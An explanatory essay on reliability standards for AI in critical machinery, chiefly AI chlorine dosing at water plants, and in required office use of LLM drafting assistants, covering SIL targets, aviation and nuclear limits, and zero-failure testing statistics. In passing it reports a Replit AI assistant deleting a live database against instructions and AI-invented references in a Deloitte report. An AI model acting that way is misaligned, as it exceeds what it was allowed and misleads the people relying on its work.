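# Reliability and debugging standards for AI in critical machinery and required workplace use

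## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for pumps, relays and aircraft parts, and later applied it to the computers that run them. Reliability is now a concern for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because utilities and companies have begun to give AI systems work in which a mistake can hurt people or cost them money.

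At a drinking-water plant, an AI system uses sensor readings of the water's flow, temperature, cloudiness and remaining chlorine to set how fast pumps add more chlorine. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much makes the water unfit to drink, and a town may drink it before anyone notices either error.

An employer requires its office staff to draft letters and reports with an AI assistant. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to typed requests. An employee reads each draft before it goes out. A bad draft causes no physical harm, but it can still do damage. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite the case of the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which gave the Australian government a report containing references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation,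 both apparently generated by AI.

### Faults, errors and failures

Everyday English uses "failure", "error" and "fault" almost interchangeably, but engineers distinguish them, mostly along the lines set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers stops being correct, which people outside the system can see. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose a water plant's AI predicts how much chlorine the water will use up, and it learned from records that contain no flood. The gap in the records is the fault. When a flood comes, the AI predicts that the muddy water will use up only a little chlorine, and this wrong prediction is the error. The failure is the weak dose that goes into the water.

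A fault does not always lead to a failure. It stays dormant until something triggers it, so the plant may run for years without a flood, and many errors never affect the system's output. When one part of a larger system fails, that failure is a fault in the larger system. If the drafting assistant invents a court ruling, the assistant has failed, but the office has only acquired a fault. The office fails when the letter goes out with the ruling still in it. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification exactly but the specification described the job badly, which matters a good deal for AI.

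A dangerous failure can lead to harm, like the weak chlorine dose. If the AI instead raised a false alarm and closed the outlet for an hour, the plant would lose an hour's output but nobody would fall ill. Engineers who work to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, call this kind of needless shutdown a safe failure. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* quotes the definition.

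The chlorine controller runs continuously, so the useful measure is its failure rate, the number of dangerous failures per hour, per year or per mile. One dangerous underdose in ten years is a rate of 0.1 a year. A pressure-relief valve is rarely needed, so the useful measure is its probability of failure on demand, which ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines as the chance that the device will be in a failed state when it is needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes IEC 61508, gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and that must cut the risk by a factor of 150. A valve that sticks once in every 150 demands achieves that reduction.

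The two figures are multiplied together. In another of the IEC's examples, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A safety function that fails once in every 80 times it is needed lengthens that interval to about 800 years (10 × 80), provided that whatever triggers the hazard does not also disable the safety function.

Hardware wears out at rates a manufacturer can measure on a test bench, whereas software fails because of mistakes that are there from the first day. Such a mistake causes a failure whenever the right input arrives, and engineers call this a systematic failure, as opposed to a random one. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents with control systems, in which the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation in 6%. The sample is small, but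 it clearly suggests that most failures, about two thirds in this study, have causes that are present before the system enters service.

AI failures are mostly systematic. Chance comes from outside the system, from how often the river brings water that the system handles badly. A failure rate for the water plant's AI therefore means little unless we know which river it applies to.

### What a reliability claim needs

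A claim that an AI system is reliable is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. Pan and colleagues draw these three requirements as a triangle.

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable ways of reaching a right answer, such as unauthorised actions or breaches of privacy. For the drafting assistant, someone has to decide whether a clumsy sentence counts as a failure (probably not), whether an invented reference does (surely), and whether it still counts if the employee catches it. The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which the system was designed and tested, covering who uses it, what inputs it receives and which other tools it depends on. At the water plant, that would be a range of temperatures and cloudiness, with the sensors in working order. Evidence of reliability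 comes from testing before the system enters service and monitoring afterwards, and it remains valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

How reliable a self-driving car appears depends on how its failures are counted. Companies that tested these cars in California had to report disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analyzed the 479 disengagements that four companies recorded from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove many more miles. Per thousand miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Even this rate leaves out cases where a car drives dangerously and nobody takes over, because they aren't recorded as disengagements.

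Most published figures about AI are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The headline score is usually average accuracy, the share of tasks the system gets right. A score of 90% includes no useful definition of failure, because a formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failed task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. The score also doesn't specify an envelope, the range of conditions in which the system can be expected to work. It covers only the tasks the benchmark's makers collected, so staff at the water plant can't tell from it how the system will cope with the river in August.

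An average success rate is weak evidence of reliability because systems with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two AI assistants each attempt the same set of tasks ten times. One always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing at any task on any attempt. Both score 90%, but the first gets 90% of the tasks right all ten times, and the second does so for only about 35% of them (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). An office can work around the first assistant's failures by not giving it the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second, which may fail at any task.

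Accuracy is still useful when the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the system will face in service and someone has defined what counts as a failure. One minus the accuracy is then a decent estimate of the probability of failure per task. But a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether anyone has defined failure or specified the operating conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that accuracy rose across 15 models released over 24 months, while the overall reliability score improved only a little. They tested the models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and combining the measures into one score requires judgement. They deliberately left safety out of the overall score so that averaging could not hide a rare disaster.

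### Written software and learned software

An ordinary program could also set the chlorine dose. An engineer would write its rules, such as opening the valve a little further when the remaining chlorine drops below some limit. A colleague can compare each rule with the specification and, after a bad dose, look for the line responsible. Rule-based programs like this are still competitive. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that the successful entries in a 2025 contest on AI for chlorination ranged from written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

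A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how South Korea's state water company uses such a system to set chemical doses at its working plants. The models learn from one to three years of operating records. The system sorts incoming water into one of ten types by its temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, then predicts the right injection rate, with separate models for conditions such as heavy rain and algae. K-water's engineers can state the result they want, but nobody wrote out the steps for reaching it. A reviewer therefore cannot check the system by reading it and has to test it, and the tests cover only conditions that the testers thought of or that appear in the records.

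AI systems are also harder to repair for the same reason. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other security agencies, lists the difficulty of diagnosing and correcting errors as a risk of AI. It also lists drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model receives data unlike its training data. For example, changes in a river can make a model less accurate even if no one changes the software.

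LLMs also differ because their engineers usually build in randomness, so the same request can produce a different draft an hour later. Other learned systems can be repeatable. K-water's methods include random forests, which combine many simple decision trees and, once trained, always return the same prediction for the same readings. People who call AI unpredictable often fail to distinguish these two kinds of system. Even a perfectly repeatable model can be wrong, as the chlorine model may be during a flood.

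Updates also make reliability harder to establish. An engineer who changes one rule in a written program can see what changed. Retraining alters a great many numbers at once, and the new model may do worse on cases the old one handled, so evidence of its reliability has to be gathered as it would be for a new system. The office is in a weaker position than the water plant because it usually rents its model. A software library kept at one version will behave the same way years later, but according to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers update the models they host without always issuing a list of changes, and they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release.

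The trials in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) show some of what can go wrong. The researchers gave programming requests to several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript when the job called for Python, and others failed a task on processing lists of items. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the researchers read as a sign that the provider had silently changed something. They may be right, but the trials were small and manual, and the model's ordinary randomness could explain a single failed test just as well. The effect on an employer is the same whether the cause is a silent change or randomness.

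Pan and colleagues conclude that whenever the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes, someone should document the change and retest whatever it affects. This is in tension with CISA's advice to keep refining models with fresh plant data, because each refinement may improve the model but also makes the existing evidence of its reliability out of date. Changes also caused problems in older control systems, where those made after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of those 34 British incidents.

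### From advice to control

Much of the AI in infrastructure does not control equipment. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, lists predictive maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and support for operators' decisions among the uses in energy and water. Its researchers also find limited visibility of where organisations deploy AI, so any count is a guess. According to CISA, predictive models are used close to the machines in operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment), while LLMs are used mostly in business offices. Some industries have hardly started using AI. Najat Amin, a doctoral student at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, says in Arab News' *How AI is reshaping the desalination industry in Saudi Arabia* that most AI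 for desalination is somewhere between laboratory models and pilot projects.

Safety depends heavily on whether the AI advises or controls. An advisory system makes recommendations to a person, who decides what to do. A closed-loop system acts on its own output, reads the result from sensors and acts again. CISA urges caution with closed-loop systems because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it.

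From April 2022 to July 2024, a model at a treatment plant in Tucson, Arizona, advised operators on settings for blowing air through wastewater, which uses a lot of power. The operators followed its recommendations 65% of the time, according to *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants*, and cut power use by an estimated 15 to 20%. The 65% figure doesn't show whether they were right not to follow the rest. In a closed loop, every recommendation, good or bad, goes to the valves without an operator deciding whether to follow it.

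Some operators already let AI control equipment directly. Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that the South Korean company SK ecoplant had AI that suggested settings to staff at its water-treatment plants and incinerators, and announced in August 2024 that the AI would now apply them itself. K-water has gone furthest. At its plant in Hwaseong, operators used to run laboratory tests, consult a reference table and set the chemical dose by hand, and they could take more than 30 minutes to deal with a sudden change in the water. The AI now repeats its analysis every one to five minutes and adjusts the dose itself. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government says human involvement in setting the chemical rates is minimal. K-water has extended the system to 43 plants.

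The speed is a real gain, since half an hour of the wrong dose is also a hazard. K-water also advertises "zero human error", which is fair in that operators no longer set the dose, but the claim doesn't cover how often the AI sets it wrong. The results that K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports for autonomous operation are savings, including a cut of more than 4% in chemical costs, rather than failure rates. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from a scheme that certifies infrastructure projects, credits the system with ending the reliance on manual intervention in crises such as heavy rain. But three years of records probably contain fewer examples of these crises than of normal operation.

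CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. But an advisory system can still determine what happens if people act on its output without checking it. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician follows it and does the wrong maintenance, although no single component seems to have failed. The drafting assistant is also advisory, since an employee reads every draft. But if the employer sets a pace that leaves no time to look up the references, the client receives whatever the assistant wrote.

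## What failure rates do other industries accept, and why those?

Engineers in process control, aviation, nuclear power and car-making work to numerical targets for dangerous failures. The targets are so small that they write them as powers of ten, where 10⁻⁴ is one in 10,000 and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.

Designers who follow IEC 61508 assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the loosest, to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level sets one permitted range for the probability of failure each time the function is needed and another for the probability of failure per hour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the hourly range to functions needed more than once a year. The chlorine controller runs continuously, so the hourly range applies to it.

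| Target | Per demand | Per hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Random hardware failures in one safety function |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Random hardware failures in one safety function |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Random hardware failures in one safety function |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Random hardware failures in one safety function |
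| Airliners, catastrophic failure | – | 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | One way in which the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe |
| US nuclear reactors, core damage | – | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (about 10⁻⁸ per hour) | Everything that could damage one reactor's core |
| Cars, highest level of ISO 26262 | – | 10⁻⁸ or less | Random hardware failures |

The software firm itemis and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* list the same hourly SIL bands. The aviation figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for certifying airliners. The nuclear figure comes from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for owners who want to change a licensed plant. For cars, the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) gives the limit in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, as 10 FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is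 one failure in a billion hours (In Compliance Magazine).

The figures in the hourly column aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that cars are ten times less safe than aircraft. An airliner can have many catastrophic failure conditions, each with its own 10⁻⁹ limit, whereas the NRC's figure covers a whole reactor. The car figure is an average over the vehicle's operating life, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018), so a part that wears out could exceed it in its last years and still comply.

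### Where the numbers come from

The aviation figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. It reasoned that Concorde's systems should do better than that, with less than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check the total proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that no more than 100 failure conditions could cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

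The best-known number in safety engineering rests on a rough estimate and a guessed round number. The FAA has kept it because airliners designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better reason than the arithmetic. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators also plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although the assumption of 100 failure conditions describes a large aircraft.

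The permitted probability of a failure depends on how bad the result would be. The FAA sorts failures into five classes. The limit is 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones, 10⁻⁵ for major ones and 10⁻³ for minor ones, and failures with no effect on safety have no limit. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the designer thinks it is, and it won't accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen. In a water plant, the rule against single failures would mean that an AI could not be the only safeguard between the chlorine tank and the town.

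The NRC based its reactor safety goals on how much harm the public should bear. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a proposed revision of the goals the commission adopted in 1986, states that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's existing risk of sudden accidental death. If accidents each year kill 5 in every 10,000 people, the plant may add 5 deaths per 10 million. The same 0.1% applies to cancer.

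Deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate, so the NRC uses damage to the reactor core as a stand-in. The 1986 policy gave no figure for core damage. According to NRC (1997), the commission's advisory committee proposed 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year in 1987. At that rate, 100 reactors would together average about one case of core damage per century. The NRC treats the figure as a guide, and its newest licensing rule lets developers use risk measures tailored to their own designs, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*.

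The NRC also limits how much risk a change to an existing plant may add. It will not normally consider a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by more than 10⁻⁵. It will consider one that adds less than 10⁻⁶ even if the owner hasn't calculated the plant's total. A water company could set a similar limit when it adds AI to a plant that already works. It would then have to estimate how much risk the AI adds instead of relying on the plant's good record.

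Under ISO 26262, carmakers grade a hazard by its severity, how often drivers meet the situation, and how likely they are to regain control. A hazard that could kill can get a low grade if the analysts expect drivers to regain control. That expectation needs evidence, especially when the driver has handed the task to a machine and may not be paying attention.

### A risk budget for the water plant

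Suppose a water company decides that no customer should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of chlorine poisoning, and suppose a harmful overdose would poison about one customer in five. Each plant could then have an overdose at most once in 20,000 years, because a 1 in 20,000 chance of an overdose times a 1 in 5 chance of being poisoned by it is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a company with 43 plants, the number K-water runs with its AI, would expect one overdose in about 465 years.

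This budget covers the whole plant. A pump can stick at full speed, a sensor can read low, a supplier can deliver chlorine of the wrong strength, and an employee can type 12 instead of 1.2. Any of these can cause an overdose even if the AI works perfectly. If the company splits the budget equally among these four causes and the AI, the AI's share is one overdose in 100,000 years. That is 10⁻⁵ per year, or about 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is at the strictest end of SIL 4.

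No vendor could support that claim for a learned dosing system. IEC 61508 does not allow a designer to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control system that was not built to the standard. That rate is 0.088 failures a year, or about one every 11 years. The company should therefore assume that the AI will command a harmful dose about once every 11 years, and its other protections must stop all but one in about 8,800 of those commands. A pump limiter that fails once in 100 demands, followed by a chlorine alarm that closes the outlet and also fails once in 100, would stop all but one in 10,000, unless something disables both at once.

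Engineers call this way of dividing up a risk "layers of protection analysis." IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) includes it among its example methods for choosing a SIL. The result depends heavily on the starting figures, and the ones here are invented. But the method shows why a vendor's accuracy score isn't enough to judge the risk. An AI that resets the dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. At 99.9% accuracy, about 105 of them are wrong, and the score doesn't measure how many of those could hurt anyone.

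### Software gets a grade instead of a number

"SIL 3 software" is software that its developers wrote and checked by the methods IEC 61508 asks for at SIL 3. The label doesn't mean that anyone has shown the software to fail less than once in 10 million hours, because the SIL figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay burning out. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reprints the IEC's explanation that designers can generally demonstrate they have met the figures only for those failures, and have to judge software qualitatively. The SIL does affect how rigorously they must meet the standard's requirements, as Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* explains.

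Aviation has the same arrangement. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, assigns software to one of five levels, from A to E, based on the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Probability limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
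| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | none | E | 0 |

The objectives concern the work, such as whether every requirement leads to code that carries it out. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the outcome. The probability limits apply to the aircraft's failure conditions, and engineers calculate those probabilities from hardware failures, so nobody has to show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

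Regulators judge software by its requirements, reviews, tests and paperwork because its failure rate is so hard to establish. Software has no rate of wear to measure, and showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by running the program would take far more hours than anyone has. For complex systems, the FAA says, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, adds that software has sharp choice points, where a slightly different input can produce completely different behaviour. A good record in one setting may therefore mean little in another that looks almost identical.

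Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems at the University of Bielefeld, doesn't think this is good enough. IEC 61508 is supposed to be based on acceptable risk, which requires setting an acceptable failure rate, yet the standard omits that step for software because nobody knows how to do it. Some people, he notes, would call that incoherent. He also points out that no one has reliably shown that a good process causes good software. He wants developers to prove properties of the program itself, such as that the code does what the design requires.

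*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how an unrealistic failure probability for software can mislead engineers. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Analysts often enter an absurdly small figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, so C looks like the only part worth improving. If the realistic figure for the program is 10⁻², then the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times the probability that C fails, and the money spent improving C should have gone to the program or its backup.

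Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also shows that software reliability can sometimes be quantified. Engineers estimated the reliability of the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1990s, and a modern computer can test every possible input to a small enough program in a day. He also accepts that the large amount of safety-critical software in use is evidence that grading the development process works. Ladkin is right that a grade is not a failure rate, but the airline industry's experience is some evidence in favor of grading.

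But that experience is with hand-written software. DO-178C's objectives assume that somebody wrote down what each part of the program should do and that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code. Nobody can do this for K-water's models, however carefully their developers document the data and training. Developers of learned systems therefore lack both a believable failure rate and the traceable development records that regulators accept in its place.

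### Deciding what is good enough

A target rate is only one way to decide whether a system is safe enough. In Britain, the owner of a hazardous plant must make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding a protection unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A water company that already met its budget of 5 overdoses in 100,000 plant-years would still have to fit a cheap pump limiter. The rule depends on honest estimates, and Ashmore worries that owners who leave software out of theirs can't know that their risks are ALARP.

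The American nuclear industry has a similar rule for radiation doses, "as low as reasonably achievable", which the NRC wants to reconsider as part of deregulatory changes that it expects to save money. The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal as "raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* (2026). Critics of such rules complain that a regulator can always ask for a little more.

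Another test is whether the new system is at least as safe as what it replaces. The NRC's safety goals include a version of this test, which Travers words as a risk to society "comparable to or less than" that of other viable ways to generate electricity. At the water plant, the system would be compared with operators who set the dose by hand. Their slowness is a disadvantage, as it was at K-water's Hwaseong plant. But to make the comparison, the company needs to know how often its operators got the dose dangerously wrong, and it may never have kept count. The test is also lenient at a badly run plant, where almost any new system would pass.

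Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made the best-known case for releasing such cars early in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled road deaths under a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. While the cars are held back, human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes, and developers miss out on road experience that would help them improve the cars.

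This is a strong argument, and people who want to wait have to explain why the extra deaths are worth it. But there are some good replies.

A drunk driver causes one crash, but a fault in a self-driving system is in every car that runs it, so a bad update could wipe out a 10% safety advantage overnight. Similarly, a dosing model could misjudge floodwater at every treatment plant on a river during the same storm. Defenders of early release can correctly answer that a repair also reaches every car at once, but the repair comes after the crashes. An average of past crashes won't reveal a shared fault that nothing has triggered yet.

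Early release can also move risk from some people to others. Self-driving cars that save many drunk drivers but hit a few more pedestrians could reduce total deaths, and the pedestrians would have reason to object. A rule that counts only total deaths would allow this. The NRC guards against it with two separate goals. Society's total risk must compare well with the alternatives, and no individual may bear significant additional risk.

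The average human driver is a weak benchmark because the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted people. A sober, attentive driver is already safer than average, probably by more than 10%, and could be worse off in a car that just passes the test. Kalra and Groves could reply that total deaths would still fall. Deaths would fall if the cars replaced drivers of every kind, but not if the careful drivers were the ones who bought them.

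The case for early release is strongest where the existing system kills many people and each failure of the new one does little harm. Roads fit that description fairly well. Well-run drinking water systems don't, because serious overdoses are rare and a single one can reach a whole town, so the company would gain little safety by releasing early. It can also get much of the experience without the risk by letting the AI recommend doses while operators decide, as the Tucson wastewater plant did with its air settings.

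Most of the office drafting assistant's failures would fall into the FAA's lowest class, which covers failures with no effect on safety and sets no limit on their probability. Comparing its drafts with the staff's own is therefore a sensible test. But the objections to using the average driver as a benchmark also apply here. Every office that uses the same model gets the same tendency to invent references, and the fair comparison is with an employee who looks references up.

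## How much testing would show that an AI system meets such a rate?

The most direct way to check a failure rate is to run the system and count its failures. A system fit for dangerous work will usually finish its test without failing, so the tester needs to know how much a test with no failures proves.

### The zero-failure rule

A device that fails once in every 100 uses on average has a 37% chance of working 100 times in a row (0.99^100), so 100 straight successes are poor evidence that a device fails less often than that. Its chance of working 300 times in a row is only 5%. A tester who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the device fails less than once in 100 uses. The "95%" means that a device with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

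The same reasoning works for any small failure probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the tester needs the n that makes this 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, n is about 3/p. For a system that runs continuously, p is the failure rate per hour and n is the number of hours tested. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total, and after two failures about 6.3/p.

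Testing can show that a system meets some target rates. A relief valve at the strict end of SIL 3 must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and showing this takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A test bench that works the valve once a minute can run them in about three weeks. An employer who wants the drafting assistant to make a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts needs to check 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors.

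Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The water company's risk budget allowed each plant one chlorine overdose in 20,000 years. If the AI had no other protection around it, the company would need 60,000 plant-years without an overdose to show that the AI met this limit, which would take its 43 plants about 1,400 years.

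### Two shortcuts that don't work

Because of these numbers, engineers have looked for ways around the rule. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the two most promising in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and rejected both. Their example is a flight computer allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which works out to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would take about 1.1 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. They add that test budgets for systems this expensive rarely cover more than ten copies.

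The first shortcut is to predict the failure rate from the history of repairs. Developers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again. Failures become rarer over time, and a "reliability-growth model" fits a curve to the trend and extends it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted line implied that each further repair would cut the chance of failure by a factor of about four. On that trend the program would be good enough for the flight computer after 23 repairs.

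But the developers have to find the 23rd bug before they can fix it. That bug would cause a failure about once in 100 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs a second they would wait about 340,000 years to see it. Its failures are nearly as rare as the ones they want to rule out, so the model saves them very little testing. They also have to assume that a line through six points holds for another 17. For a learned system, that assumption is harder to believe because retraining can add new faults while removing old ones.

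The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program from the same specification and let the versions vote on each answer. Suppose there are three, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. The system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If the versions fail independently, the chance of that is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, and a program that runs once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. This figure comes from multiplying probabilities rather than from testing, and the multiplication is valid only if one version's failures have no connection with another's.

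If the versions' failures are connected, the chance of a joint failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment could show that very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that joint failures would happen about once in 3 billion hours if the versions were independent. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested for 100 years would probably see none. They would conclude that the versions are independent, and their estimate of the joint failure rate would be too low by a factor of about 300.

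A water company that has three AI models vote on the dose faces the same problem. If all three learned from records with no floods, they may all underdose during the first flood. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents that shared an underlying model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of the parts.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The water plant seems to be such a system. Its AI resets the dose every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, so 60,000 plant-years would include about 6.3 billion decisions. If a computer can simulate each decision in a tenth of a second, 100 computers could simulate them all in about ten weeks.

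Simulated testing on 100 computers would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't prove the rate. The simulator would have to produce 60,000 years of a river's behaviour, with floods, algae and broken sensors in the right proportions, and a company like K-water has only one to three years of records to base it on. If the simulated river floods half as often as the real one, the calculated failure rate could be half the true one. Someone also has to know the correct dose in each case, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

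### Starting with an opinion

Engineers begin testing with some knowledge of a system, because they have reviewed its design and know how similar systems have behaved. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines how far this prior knowledge can help. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. In their example, commercial aviation, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the engineers' initial confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹. They also argued that the engineers' other evidence could not justify that figure. Strigini restated the argument in a message that Jones (2025) quotes at length in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

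An example shows why the test adds so little. Say an engineer is 90% sure that a flight program fails once in a billion hours on average, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000 hours. If the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the engineer's confidence should rise to only 90.1%, because the worse program would also pass that test 99% of the time. The test would be useful for ruling out a much worse program, since one that fails every 100 hours on average has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing.

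An engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate can't claim much either. If every possible rate seems equally likely beforehand, then after t years without a failure, the chance of another s years without one is t/(t + s). A dosing system that has run for three years without an overdose would have a 3 in 13 chance, about 23%, of lasting ten more. That is surely too low for a well-designed system, but a higher estimate needs other evidence. For hand-written software, some of that evidence comes from comparing the code with the requirements. The developers of a learned dosing model have much less of it, so their claim depends more on the tests.

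### Tests that resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that the trials are independent, and that the system doesn't change. Strigini agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still thinks the calculation is worth doing, because if the tests don't support a claim even under ideal conditions, they certainly don't support it under real ones.

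The AI at the water plant makes 105,000 dosing decisions a year, but these amount to far fewer independent trials. The river hardly changes in the five minutes between decisions, so if the AI misjudges muddy water, it may get every decision wrong for a whole day. If storms are the main danger and the river has four big ones a year, a year of operation is closer to four trials, and a dry year might provide none.

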